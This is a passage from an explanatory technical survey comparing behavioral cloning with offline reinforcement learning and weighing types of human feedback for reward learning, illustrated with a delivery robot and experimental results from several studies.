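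Kumar and colleagues compared this one-step method with CQL on seven Atari games, using data that mixed a trained agent's play with its early, nearly random play. On a normalised scale, CQL scored 87 to the one-step method's 26 on Breakout, and 158 to its 30 on Asterix. The one-step method scored higher on Pong and Q*bert. The researchers had tuned the one-step method by running it in the games, an advantage that CQL did not have.

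### The price of imperfect demonstrations

To find out how good a log has to be before copying is the better choice, Kumar and colleagues prove a bound for each method in terms of the coverage coefficient

$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Here d*(s, a) is the share of the optimal policy's steps spent taking action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the share of records in the dataset with that state and action. If the optimal policy spends 2% of its steps easing right at the door and 1% of the records are of this, the ratio d*/μ is 2. C* is the largest such ratio over all states and actions. It is infinite if the optimal policy ever takes an action that the log doesn't contain for that state, and it equals 1 only if the log has the same mix of states and actions as the optimal policy. At C* = 1.01, up to about 1% of the records can come from other behavior.

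The analysis assumes a finite number of states S and a total reward of at most 1 per attempt, as with a delivered-or-not reward. N is the number of recorded transitions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected gap to the optimal policy is at most

$$\text{cloning: }\ \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N},\qquad \text{offline RL: }\ \sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}}+\frac{C^*SH}{N}.$$

The first term for cloning is the performance lost by copying the demonstrator's mistakes. It doesn't contain N, so more recordings of the same quality don't reduce it. The second term comes from states that are missing from the log. For offline reinforcement learning, both terms shrink as the log grows, but halving the square root takes four times the data.

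With 50 states, a horizon of 100 and 100,000 transitions, SH/N is 0.05. The bounds then come to:

| C* | Cloning | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 1.01 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 1.1 | above 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | above 1 | 0.42 |

An attempt can lose at most 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. In this example the order flips at a C* of about 1.0045. At that value, less than half a percent of the records differ from what the optimal policy would do, and few human operators are that consistent.

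These numbers are upper bounds, not predicted scores. A clone trained at C* = 1.01 may deliver every parcel if the stray 1% are wobbles in the middle of the hall. The formulas also leave out constants, which may differ between the two methods. Kumar and colleagues prove that at C* = 1 no method can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of SH/N, so cloning is optimal there in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

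The bounds also treat each state separately, so the second cloning term probably overstates the error of modern networks. Foster and colleagues showed that the horizon can drop out of this term for such networks if the demonstrator is consistent. The first term still applies, because their result only compares the clone with its demonstrator.

### The door, the noisy log and the new starting point

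Kumar and colleagues identify three conditions under which rewards can help even when the demonstrations are good or nearly so.

**Few critical states.** Dozens of steering commands in the hall lead to a delivery, but only a few do at the door. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if a large set of actions have values within a small margin of the best one and all other actions are clearly worse. In such states, rewards let the algorithm settle quickly on an action that is good enough, while a clone is still trained to reproduce the operators' exact mix of commands, including the occasional bad one. Neither method has an advantage at the door. In a task like walking along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal, every state is critical and the benefit of rewards disappears.

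The proof covers a simplified case in which states appear in the log exactly as often as they would under the optimal policy, every action appears in every state a minimum number of times, and critical states make up at most 1/H of the steps, or about one step per attempt. The delivery robot spends perhaps 20 of its 600 steps in the doorway, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, although judging from the task, the reasoning probably still does.

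**Noisy data with good coverage.** Failed drives contain information that a clone can't use. A clone trained on drives that scrape the frame learns to scrape it, while a value-based method learns how much scraping lowers the reward and which positions tend to lead to scraping. If the noise gives enough coverage of the states on the optimal route, including those that even the best policy rarely visits, the bound for offline reinforcement learning grows with the square root of the task length H, while the bound for cloning grows with H. Making the task four times as long then doubles the first bound and quadruples the second.

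Such data can be easy to get. An engineer who has trained a clone and tested it in actual runs already has recordings of its failures. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding these runs to the demonstrations and training on both. In driving, engineers can simulate short detours from recorded positions and label them as failures.

**Changed starting states.** C* is above 1 when every operator started from the east entrance but the robot will start from the west, even if the operators drove perfectly. Kumar and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where the agent slips in a random direction 10% of the time. Cloning did best when the recorded and actual starting points matched, but both offline reinforcement learning methods they tried did much better than cloning when the starting points differed.

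An engineer can't calculate C* or count the critical states from a log, since both depend on the optimal policy, which nobody knows yet. The engineer can instead ask whether most situations leave several good options or allow an easy recovery, and whether the log contains some variety around the good route. Kumar and colleagues recommend at least trying offline reinforcement learning if either is true.

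### What happened in the experiments

The largest gains came from three simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to open a drawer and grasp an object inside it. In two of the tasks, the arm must first clear an obstruction. For each task, a scripted controller produced 5,000 successful demonstrations, and a noisier version produced another 5,000 attempts, many of which failed. The cloned policies learned from the successful demonstrations.

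| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear an object away, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close another drawer, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

Most of the difference is between the last two columns, where the algorithm is the same and only the data change. On the first task, switching from cloning to CQL added 9 percentage points, and then switching to noisy data added another 62. The noisy data would presumably have been of little use without an algorithm that learns from failures, but the comparison doesn't include a clone trained on the noisy attempts, which would test this. A script generated all of the data, so the noise was more regular than human error.

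The clones failed on at least two-thirds of their attempts, even though they were trained on 5,000 examples of a controller succeeding. Better cloning methods might have closed part of the gap.

The results were closer when both methods had expert data. Kumar and colleagues tested eleven combinations of task and dataset: the three drawer tasks, four maze settings and four tasks for a simulated human-like hand. Tuned CQL had the higher average on eight, cloning had the higher average on two, and both scored zero on one. Cloning did better at opening a door with the hand (86.3% against 79.1%) and in a large maze (4.8% against zero). Several of CQL's leads were small compared with the variation between training runs. In the medium maze, for example, CQL reached 55.9% and cloning 53.2%. When the demonstrations began from many different points in that maze, CQL rose to 67.0% and cloning stayed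 at about 55%.

Without tuning, CQL had a higher average than cloning on only one of the eleven combinations, by less than three points, and it reached only 20.8% in the medium maze. So the choice between rewards and copying depends partly on whether someone has the time and skill to tune.

Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without running the policy, by watching the average Q-value during training. If it rose and then kept falling, they took this as a sign of overfitting. In that case, they used dropout, randomly switching off 40% of the units in the value network's layers at each training step, and chose the first policy saved after the peak. If the Q-values levelled off, they concluded that the network was not using its full capacity and added a term to the training loss to correct this. In the mazes and hand tasks, they also tried several strengths for the pessimism penalty and kept the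 weakest that prevented the values from diverging.

Kumar and colleagues gave the clones an advantage here by reporting the best version found during training. Choosing that version requires test runs, which the owner of a fixed dataset may not be able to do. But the recipe for tuning CQL did not always help. In the Atari experiments with expert data, it raised CQL's score on Asterix from 45 to 80, but lowered it on Enduro from 142 to 127 and on Q*bert from 106 to 99.

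### Cloning wins on human demonstrations

A year earlier, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had found nearly the opposite in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. They collected demonstrations from people steering robot arms remotely, with one set from a single experienced operator and another from six operators of mixed skill. For two simple tasks, they also had data from partly trained reinforcement learning agents. The table gives success rates in simulation for some of these datasets.

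| Task and source of data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, learning agents | 65.3% | 70.7% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| Move a can, learning agents | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Move a can, one skilled operator | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% | 38.0% |
| Put a nut on a rod, one skilled operator | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Two arms pass a hammer, six operators | 11.3% | 65.3% | 2.6% | 0% |
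| Move a can, one success and one failure per start | 64.0% | 70.0% | 44.7% | 6.0% |

BCQ beat cloning on the machine-generated data but lost on nearly all of the human data. The result in the bottom row counts most against using rewards. For every starting position, people recorded one success and one failure, so the reward identifies which attempt to follow. BCQ still did worse than cloning, which copied both attempts without using the reward.

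Kumar and colleagues blame poor tuning for at least some of the earlier results. They also cite *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, a 2021 study by Florence and colleagues, which reported better cloning results than earlier work on benchmarks where offline reinforcement learning had seemed superior. They leave open whether different tuning habits caused the disagreement. However, Mandlekar and colleagues tested saved versions of every policy in 50 trial runs each and reported the best one, so choosing the wrong version can't explain CQL's 6%, though a poorly regularised value network still could.

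Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, suggest another explanation, which is that human demonstrations differ from most simulated ones. The movements stay within a narrow band, each action depends heavily on earlier ones, and people use many different strategies. Learning values requires comparing alternative actions, and a narrow band contains few of them. The dependence on earlier actions is a problem because Q-learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant. If an operator pauses because of something that happened three seconds ago, the data will show different actions following the same picture, with nothing in the picture to explain the difference. Cloning has this problem too, which fits the large gain from memory on the hammer task, but even the clone without memory usually beat BCQ on human data.

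The four hand tasks in Kumar and colleagues' experiments also used human demonstrations. Tuned CQL scored higher than copying on hammering a nail, lower on opening the door and about the same on the other two. So among these results on human demonstrations, the ones more favorable to rewards are roughly a draw.

Cloning has also improved since. The book *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cloning alone matches many popular offline reinforcement learning methods on D4RL if the policy is a diffusion model or a related network, which can represent several distinct good actions in one state. Action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, can matter just as much. On two simulated tasks with human-like data, Park and Levine found that clones choosing one action at a time failed almost completely, even with unlimited demonstrations, while clones committing to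 25 at a time worked. The clones that scored 14.5% to 33.2% on the drawer tasks predate both techniques, so gaps of 60 or 70 points might not recur if the tests were rerun today.

### Long tasks and a billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data alone would fix offline reinforcement learning's shortcomings. They used up to a billion simulated transitions per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks were steering a humanoid through a giant maze, solving two versions of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and rearranging eight cubes. The researchers kept other conditions easy by giving the policy exact positions instead of camera images and data that covered what it needed.

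None of the three offline reinforcement learning methods tested, which included IQL, solved all the tasks, and neither did flow cloning, an expressive form of cloning. All four failed completely on the cube tasks. Success rates often levelled off well below 100% as the data grew. A network 35 times larger, which took eight days to train, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

Park and colleagues attribute much of this to the chain of corrections in TD learning. Each target contains an estimate with a small error, which carries into the next target. To isolate the effect, they built a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 positions, where one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. At long horizons, standard Q-learning produced values with large errors, which were largest far from the goal. The usual training loss did not reveal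 these errors because it only compares each estimate with the next one.

The obvious fix is to use fewer links. An n-step method adds up the recorded rewards over, say, 64 steps before it uses an estimate, so a chain of 4,096 steps needs only 64 links. In Park and colleagues' experiments, this change alone substantially improved results on many tasks. However, the method credits the first action with everything that followed in the recording. If the operator steered well at step 1 and blundered at step 40, the good action looks bad. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) shows this in a small grid, where a penalty later on a recorded path lowers the values near the start and leads the policy away from the best route.

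*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) measures the trade-off with horizons of 512 to 4,096 steps. With 64-step targets, the learned values diverged as soon as any of the data were corrupted. With one-step targets, corruption did no harm, but the error grew sharply with the horizon. The paper reports that its own method stays accurate with both corrupted data and long horizons. Multi-step targets are the simplest way to handle long horizons, but they fail on noisy logs, where rewards should help most. Treating several actions as one decision avoids this problem, but *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) notes that it shortens the horizon only by a constant factor.

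Another approach is to split the task. In Park and colleagues' SHARSA, a cloned policy suggests several intermediate goals, a value function picks the most promising one, and a second cloned policy pursues it. SHARSA was the only method in their tests to achieve more than trivial success on all four tasks, though it did not reach 100% on all of them. Splitting the task also improved pure cloning without a value function, so part of the gain on long tasks does not come from rewards.

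More recent methods estimate the value of a long trip by combining the values of two shorter ones. They rely on the fact that the shortest trip from A to C can't be longer than the shortest trip from A to B plus the shortest trip from B to C. Repeated halving reduces a 4,096-step trip to single steps in 12 levels. *Transitive RL* (2025) uses this idea partly because n-step methods require careful tuning of n for each task.

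*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports progress in this family of methods. Its results include six individual tasks with a billion transitions each, in the same environments that Park and colleagues used. Flow cloning scored zero on all six, and one-step TD learning scored at most 2%. An n-step method scored between 46% and 98% on five of the tasks, and the paper's new method, DCRL, scored between 96% and 100% on the same five. On the sixth, the eight-cube task, DCRL scored zero and no method scored above 1%.

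These results show that an agent can learn long, purposeful behaviour by estimating values from data where cloning learns almost nothing. But the recordings came from scripts that wandered through the maze, moved random cubes and pressed random buttons, not from demonstrations of the tasks, so they contained little purposeful behaviour to copy. The results don't show what would happen with a few hundred human demonstrations, where Mandlekar and colleagues found that cloning did better.

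### What robot builders do now

Cloning is still the default for large robot models. Park and Levine describe it as the main basis of large-scale robot control, and *RL Token* (2026) calls it the dominant approach for general-purpose manipulation. One practical reason, according to *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, is that offline reinforcement learning suits large datasets of mixed quality, whereas in robotics it is often easier to collect successful demonstrations.

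Once robots are in use, they produce large logs of successes, failures and everything in between. *OVOGO* (2026) describes offline reinforcement learning as an emerging way to improve large robot models with such logs, since cloning can't fully use them. One system, RECAP, combines cloning with offline reinforcement learning. According to *RL Token*, it trains a value function to estimate how much better or worse than usual each action was. The robot model then trains on all the data, including demonstrations, its own attempts and human interventions, with a marker that gives more weight to the better actions. The model still learns by imitation, but the rewards determine which parts of each recording it imitates most.

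The delivery robot's owner could follow the same order. At first the log contains only joystick demonstrations, so the owner would start by training a clone. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, if a more elaborate method can't beat the clone, the log may lack the information needed to improve or the value estimates may be overfitting. After a few months of deliveries, the log will also contain scraped door frames, wrong turns and drives that an operator had to rescue. Offline reinforcement learning can use these failures to learn what to avoid, which cloning can't do.

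## Choosing which feedback to ask people for

Sometimes a log doesn't contain what the robot needs to learn, and people have to add to it. Suppose the delivery robot's owner can pay for ten more hours of human time. People could record more demonstrations by driving the robot, rate clips or choose between pairs of clips. They could also make corrections, where they watch the robot handle a stretch badly and then steer it through the same stretch properly. Demonstrations and corrections require someone who can do the task, while a rater only has to recognise when it goes well.

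### What ten hours buys

Demonstrating a task is sometimes easier than it sounds. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) put a robot arm in the lobby of a university building and recruited 40 passers-by who were not familiar with robots. Each had to use a game controller to make the arm fetch a jar of topping and pour some onto an ice cream. After at most three minutes of practice, 34 succeeded on their only try. Fourteen people also shook the jar slightly to test the grip, and 17 poured out a little topping first to check their aim. An agent trained to imitate recordings of these attempts might learn to shake the jar without learning what to do if it slips.

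Each visit took about 15 minutes, including the practice and 20 judgements of the replay, so ten hours would yield 40 such demonstrations. In an online study by the same researchers, 20 people each gave 30 ratings of a robot doing three short tasks. They took 23 minutes and 10 seconds on average, or 46 seconds per rating. Another 20 people gave progress scores, meaning the percentage of the task completed so far. Their average time was 22 minutes and 3 seconds, which was not significantly different.

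Yu and colleagues did not time preferences or corrections, so the other rows in this table are assumptions about the delivery robot.

| Human work | Time per item | Items in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration by a newcomer | 15 minutes (measured, whole visit) | 40 |
| Demonstration by a trained operator | 2 minutes (assumed: a one-minute drive and the way back) | 300 |
| Correction of a ten-second stretch | 1 minute (assumed) | 600 |
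| Rating | 46 seconds (measured) | about 780 |
| Rating of a ten-second clip | 15 seconds (assumed: 5 seconds to decide) | 2,400 |
| Preference between two ten-second clips | 25 seconds (assumed: 5 seconds to decide) | 1,440 |

The two rows for ratings differ by a factor of three, which suggests that the assumed times are optimistic. If preferences took longer than assumed by the same factor, ten hours would yield about 470 of them. But Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison because their clips lasted one or two seconds. Clip length can therefore affect how much feedback people give in a fixed time more than the type of feedback does.

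Asking several questions about the same pair adds little time, since most of the time goes into watching. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare clips of a simulated walker separately on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and how human it looked. The resulting policy could change its speed and height on request. Under the assumptions above, five questions about one pair would take 45 seconds, while one question about each of five pairs would take 125 seconds.

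### What a single answer rules out

The 300 drives by a trained operator contain 180,000 steering commands, while 1,440 preferences contain at most 1,440 bits. But many of the commands reflect the operator's habits, and a preference can provide information that no number of good drives would.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* makes this precise for rewards that are weighted sums of features. It treats every human signal as one or more claims that a trajectory ξ⁺ is at least as good as a trajectory ξ⁻:

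$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\big)\ge 0.$$

Here Φ(ξ) contains the feature totals along trajectory ξ, and w contains their weights. Each claim on its own rules out half of the possible weights. The ambiguity is the volume of weights that satisfy all the claims.

Suppose only two things matter, the penalty c for a scrape and the penalty d for arriving 30 seconds late. The robot can take a clean, prompt route, a clean route that is late, or a prompt route with a scrape. If an operator demonstrates the clean, prompt route, we learn that neither penalty is negative, which leaves a quarter of the possible combinations of c and d, but we don't learn whether a scrape is worse than a delay. If we then ask the operator to compare the other two routes and they prefer the late one, we learn that c ≥ d, which leaves an eighth. This comparison matters when a trolley blocks the clean, prompt route,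 because the robot then has to choose between the other two.

The general proof works the same way. A demonstration compares the best trajectory only with others from the same starting point. The set of all possible comparisons includes these, along with rankings between flawed trajectories. If at least one of those rankings doesn't already follow from the demonstrations, as the theorem assumes, then the full set of comparisons leaves strictly less ambiguity than the demonstrations do.

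With only a few queries, however, demonstrations can leave less ambiguity. In the example, one demonstration removed three quarters of the possibilities, while a single comparison can remove at most half. In the paper's simulation on a small grid with two reward features, demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every budget from 1 to 20 queries. One demonstration narrowed the weights to a small region, and comparisons came close to that only after about 15 queries.

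Different kinds of query also take different amounts of time. With the times assumed above, 15 comparisons take a little over six minutes and an operator's demonstration takes two, so the demonstration is still the better use of time. A newcomer's 15-minute visit would be long enough for 36 comparisons, which might make comparisons the better choice. This estimate applies a result from a tiny grid to a real building, and the simulated teacher never made a mistake.

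Asking good questions can matter more than choosing the type of feedback. In simulated mazes with lava, agents learned the reward better from randomly placed emergency stops than from random comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the lava, while in random pairs of trajectories, it was rare for only one to touch it. The robot's owner should therefore compare pairs of clips where one contains a scrape and the other doesn't.

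The pairs should also come from several buildings. The paper proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave part of the reward undetermined if that part only matters elsewhere. If the floor is always dry in the first building, comparisons recorded there can't show how bad it is to drive through a puddle.

### How much a wrong answer costs

Real raters disagree. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each gives the "right" answer independently with probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 73% agreement means that q is about 84%. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, the information in one such preference is

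$$1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\approx 0.36\ \text{bits}.$$

At that rate, 1,440 preferences contain about 520 bits. Asking three people about the same pair and taking the majority answer raises accuracy to 93%, but the three answers together give only 0.64 bits. Three answers about different pairs would give 1.09 bits, so asking about new pairs is usually a better use of time than repeating old ones.

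Better instructions can bring annotators' labels closer to those of experts. Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 people with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning, and tested ways of preparing them to label clips of a simulated left turn in traffic. Annotators who saw five examples with an expert's analysis agreed with experts more often than those who read only the task description. When the researchers also discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on clips the experts had labelled, agreement rose to 98%.

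At 98% accuracy, each preference contains 0.86 bits of information. Even if the preparation took one of the ten hours, the remaining 1,296 preferences would contain more than twice as much information as 1,440 preferences at 84% accuracy. However, the left turn may be unusually clear-cut, and filtering by agreement with experts partly guarantees that agreement will be high. Filtering also means paying for some labels that go unused. Still, spending an hour on examples seems worthwhile.

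### Ratings or preferences

A rating can contain more information than a preference, up to 3.3 bits on a scale from 1 to 10. It also contains the rater's personal standard. A simple model of the rating that person i gives to clip ξ is

$$y_i(\xi)=a_i+b_i\,R(\xi)+\text{noise},$$

where R is the clip's quality, a_i is the person's leniency and b_i is how much of the scale they use. When the same person compares two clips, a_i cancels, and b_i affects only how decisive the choice is.

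Suppose a strict rater gives clean passes a 6 and scrapes a 4, while a lenient rater gives clean passes a 9 and scrapes a 7. By chance, 90 of the strict rater's 100 clips are clean and 90 of the lenient rater's 100 are scrapes. The average rating is then 6.3 for clean passes and 6.7 for scrapes, although both raters score scrapes two points lower. Collecting more ratings with the same split of clips would average out the noise but not the bias. If either rater had been asked to compare clean passes with scrapes, they would have preferred the clean passes.

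A single rater can cause the same problem if their standards change over time. If the robot improves over two months and the rater gets stricter, a 7 in the second month may stand for better driving than an 8 in the first, and a reward model trained on all the ratings would learn to score the early driving higher. It helps to assign clips to raters at random, mix old and new clips in each session, and begin every session with the same few reference clips. Preferences between pairs of clips don't need these precautions, as long as one person compares both clips in a single sitting.

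If scores are consistent, fewer of them may be needed than pairwise comparisons. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse training with K candidate solutions for each of N mathematics problems. They calculate that this requires on the order of NK² log K pairwise labels, compared with NK direct scores, and estimate a saving of about 24-fold for eight candidates. That estimate seems too favourable to scores when the pairwise labels are free of errors, since 16 well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort eight solutions. The scores in their experiments came from a language model, so the results don't show whether human ratings would be consistent enough.

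Progress scores are an attempt to give raters a fixed scale, because everyone can see where the task starts and ends. Yu and colleagues showed five recordings of a robot making tea to two groups of 18 people. One group gave ratings from 0 to 100 and the other gave progress scores. These are the averages at the end of each recording:

| What the robot did | Rating | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 95.1 | 91.5 |
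| Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | 62.7 | 89.0 |
| Failed to pick up the stirrer and stirred without it | 23.1 | 61.3 |
| Failed to pick up the stirrer, then went back for it | 82.0 | 94.1 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and never completed the task | 91.0 | 23.4 |

The rating of 91.0 in the last row is alarming because the robot had failed. Raters apparently judged the latest movements, which looked fine, and no longer counted the lost cup against the robot. In that recording, the standard deviation between people averaged 28.3 points for ratings and 15.6 for progress scores. For a standard error of five points, we would need 32 people giving ratings but only ten giving progress scores.

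But progress scores don't measure how well the robot does the task. Dropping the cup onto the table lowered the final score by only 2.5 points, and a drive that scrapes the door frame but still reaches the desk would presumably score close to 100. Progress scores are therefore best used to replace a missing reward, with preferences covering how the robot should drive. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy on progress scores, and they leave a comparison with policies trained on other types of feedback to future work. They cite Cabi and colleagues (2019), who used large numbers of such scores as an approximate reward at every step and showed that they can guide learning.

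### Judging the reward in a clip or the quality of the decisions

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people add up the reward in each clip. If the robot is rewarded only for making the delivery, a ten-second clip at the door has a total reward of 0 however well the robot drives. The model therefore predicts that people are equally likely to choose a clean pass or a collision. People don't choose this way, because they consider what each clip will lead to.

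An alternative is that people judge regret, which is how much the robot lost compared with the best it could have done from the same starting point. Metz and colleagues cite studies by W. Bradley Knox, James MacGlashan and others in which people rated behaviour relative to their expectations. For a clip of k steps without discounting, the regret is

$$\text{regret}(\xi)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}r_t+V^*(s_k)\Big),$$

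where V*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy. Suppose an excellent driver would deliver the parcel 90% of the time from a spot in front of the door. If the clip ends with the robot through the door and V* still at 0.9, the regret is 0. If it ends with the robot wedged against the frame and V* at 0.2, the regret is 0.7. With regret in place of summed reward, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people choose the clean pass 67% of the time.

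The two models also disagree when the clips start in different places. A clip of the robot rolling the last metre to the desk has a total reward of 1, so it ranks above a flawless pass through the door on summed reward. The regret is 0 in both clips because the robot made no mistake in either.

The regret equals the sum over steps of V*(s_t) − r_t − V*(s_{t+1}), since the intermediate values cancel. An ordinary reward model can therefore fit preferences based on regret, but the number it learns for each step is then how much worse that action is than the best one available. These numbers are useful for steering through the same building, but they may be wrong after the owner moves the desk, because turning left was a mistake only while the desk was on the right.

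Human labels give some indirect evidence. Yuan and colleagues trained some agents on preferences from human annotators and others on preferences from a script that compared clips by their true reward. On nine datasets of walking and running, IQL averaged 73.3 with human labels and 73.7 with scripted ones, using the same type of reward model. With 2,000 labelled pairs per game, agents trained on human labels scored higher on two of the five Atari games, with 33.5 against 3.0 on Breakout and 11,302 against 8,171 on Q*bert. Scores on the other three games were close.

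Yuan and colleagues suggest that the scripted labels were short-sighted and that people took a wider view. This fits a finding by Metz and colleagues, who compared regret with summed reward in simulation. For walking and running, the two measures were nearly the same, because the robot earns reward at every step and its prospects are similar at the start and end of most clips. In Atari and similar games, where points are rare, many clips have no reward to sum, and regret gave a stronger signal. But nobody tested a regret model on the annotators' choices, and the Atari scores average only three training runs, which differed widely on Breakout.

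Agents trained on human labels also did well at turning left in traffic, succeeding 70% of the time, compared with 52% for scripted labels and 53% for a reward the researchers designed from eight factors. The designed reward was better for cruising and for handling cars that cut in.

The instructions should specify whether raters are to judge the agent's decisions ("Which clip shows better driving?") or its results ("In which clip did the robot achieve more?"). If some raters judge decisions and others judge results, the reward model has to fit both kinds of answer with a single number per step.

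### Clicks on single actions

People can also give feedback while the robot is moving, by pressing one button when it does something right and another when it does something wrong. TAMER, which Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, fits a model that predicts these signals and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. The method treats approval as a fixed property of the action.

In practice, approval also depends on how well the robot usually does. COACH, a method by MacGlashan and colleagues from 2017, therefore interprets each signal as an estimate of the advantage,

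$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

which is how much better an action is than what the current policy π would achieve on average from that state. Suppose a hesitant half-turn at the door leads to a delivery half of the time. While the robot delivers only 30% of its parcels from there, the half-turn has an advantage of +0.2, and the person clicks "right". Once the robot delivers 90%, the same half-turn has an advantage of −0.4 and gets a "wrong".

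COACH immediately uses each signal to update the policy it refers to, so the change of sign does no harm. In a fixed dataset, the two clicks seem to contradict each other, so the dataset should record which version of the policy the person was watching. Old clicks also become less useful as the robot improves. This is a smaller problem for preferences, because the person judges both clips with the same expectations.

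Clicks are also hard to time. The delivery robot sends ten commands a second, so a person who reacts in half a second clicks five commands too late. But clicking takes no time beyond watching the drive, so one person can give feedback on 600 full one-minute drives in ten hours.

### Six types of feedback in simulation

Metz and colleagues tested what different types of feedback can teach under equal conditions. They used ten simulated environments, six with walking, running or swimming bodies, one with a robot arm and three with road traffic. They cut clips of up to 50 steps from the behaviour of agents at different stages of training, and a program then produced 10,000 items of each type:

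- **Ratings** put each clip's return on a scale from 1 to 10.
- **Preferences** compared the returns of two clips, leaving out near-ties.
- **Demonstrations** were the best of four expert agents' runs from recorded states, and the reward model learned to rank them above random behaviour.
- **Corrections** paired those expert runs with the weaker clips they improved on.
- **Descriptions** gave a number to a group of similar situations and actions, as when a person says that driving close to a wall is bad.
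- **Descriptive preferences** compared two such groups.

For each type, the researchers trained a reward model, froze it and trained an agent to maximise its output, repeating this with five datasets.

Other types of feedback matched or beat preferences in all kinds of environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, and in three environments some types produced agents as good as the experts. In Swimmer, where a chain of segments has to swim forwards, demonstrations did best, although all types did much worse than the true reward.

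Descriptions probably did well partly because a program simulated the feedback. It averaged the true reward over each small group of situations, so the reward model received nearly correct values at 10,000 points, whereas each rating was a single rounded number for 50 steps. People would find it hard to put a number on a group of joint angles and motor forces, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people is difficult.

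The researchers also measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the true one, but the correlation did not predict how well the agents performed. The correlation was high in Ant, but the agents performed poorly. It was lower in Humanoid, yet some agents came close to the experts, particularly with demonstrations. One plausible reason is that the correlation was measured on recorded behaviour, and an agent in training soon reaches situations outside it. An owner comparing types of feedback therefore has to train a policy with each and run it, because the reward model's accuracy on held-out clips isn't enough to choose between them.

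When the program added errors to the feedback, the correlation with the true reward fell more for ratings and preferences than for descriptions. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect the errors mostly affected close calls and so led the reward model to rely on clear differences.

Combining the types had mixed results. Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single type in HalfCheetah, but no better than the average single type in Walker2d, a two-legged walking task. In preliminary runs on HalfCheetah, every pair of types without corrections did better than either type alone, but corrections, the weakest type there, tended to lower the performance of the types they were combined with. So adding a type of feedback can make the result worse, even when the labels are free.

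People take time to label data, and comparing feedback types at equal numbers of labels favours the slow ones. At 46 seconds each, 10,000 ratings would take almost 130 hours. Metz and colleagues also tried smaller datasets, which are closer to what a person could label in ten hours. All types did worse, but preferences declined relatively little, while ratings and descriptions dropped noticeably. The researchers caution that sampling from the full set may have disadvantaged ratings and descriptions, because the rating scale and the groups came from all the data. The result still gives the robot's owner a reason to spend most of the judging time on preferences rather than divide it among several types.

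## Learning from a fixed set of preferences

Suppose the robot's owner spends the ten hours collecting preferences. The owner then has a log of several thousand drives, most of which nobody has judged, and 1,440 pairs of clips with a person's choice for each pair. The owner can either fit a reward model to the pairs and use it to run offline reinforcement learning on the whole log, or train the policy directly on the pairs.

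### Labelling the whole log with a reward model

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give a procedure for the reward-model route:

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into short clips and form many candidate pairs.
2. Ask a person about a few random pairs, and fit several reward models to the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. The models differ only in their random starting weights.
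3. Find the candidate pair on which the models disagree most, ask the person about it, and train the models on the enlarged set. Repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Use the models to assign a reward to every transition in the log, including those nobody judged.
5. Run an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the relabelled log.

The robot does not move during these steps. Step 4 is why a few answers can supply rewards for many transitions. In a small simulated maze, 15 comparisons were enough to put useful rewards on a million transitions.

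If a share p of the models favours clip A, the disagreement in step 3 is p(1 − p). With seven models, a four-to-three split scores about 0.24 and a unanimous vote scores 0. Shin and colleagues also tried information gain, which takes into account the probability each model gives to A. If every model gives A a 50% chance, the gain is 0 because the models all make the same prediction. If half of them give A a 95% chance and the other half 5%, the gain is about 0.71 bits.

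Step 4 can go wrong when attempts at the task vary in length. If the compared clips are all the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the comparisons, so the zero point of the learned reward is arbitrary. But an extra 0.01 per step adds 6 points to a 600-step drive and 9 to a 900-step drive, so the robot may learn to take longer than necessary. Including some comparisons between whole drives of different lengths helps determine the zero point.

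### Training the policy on the pairs

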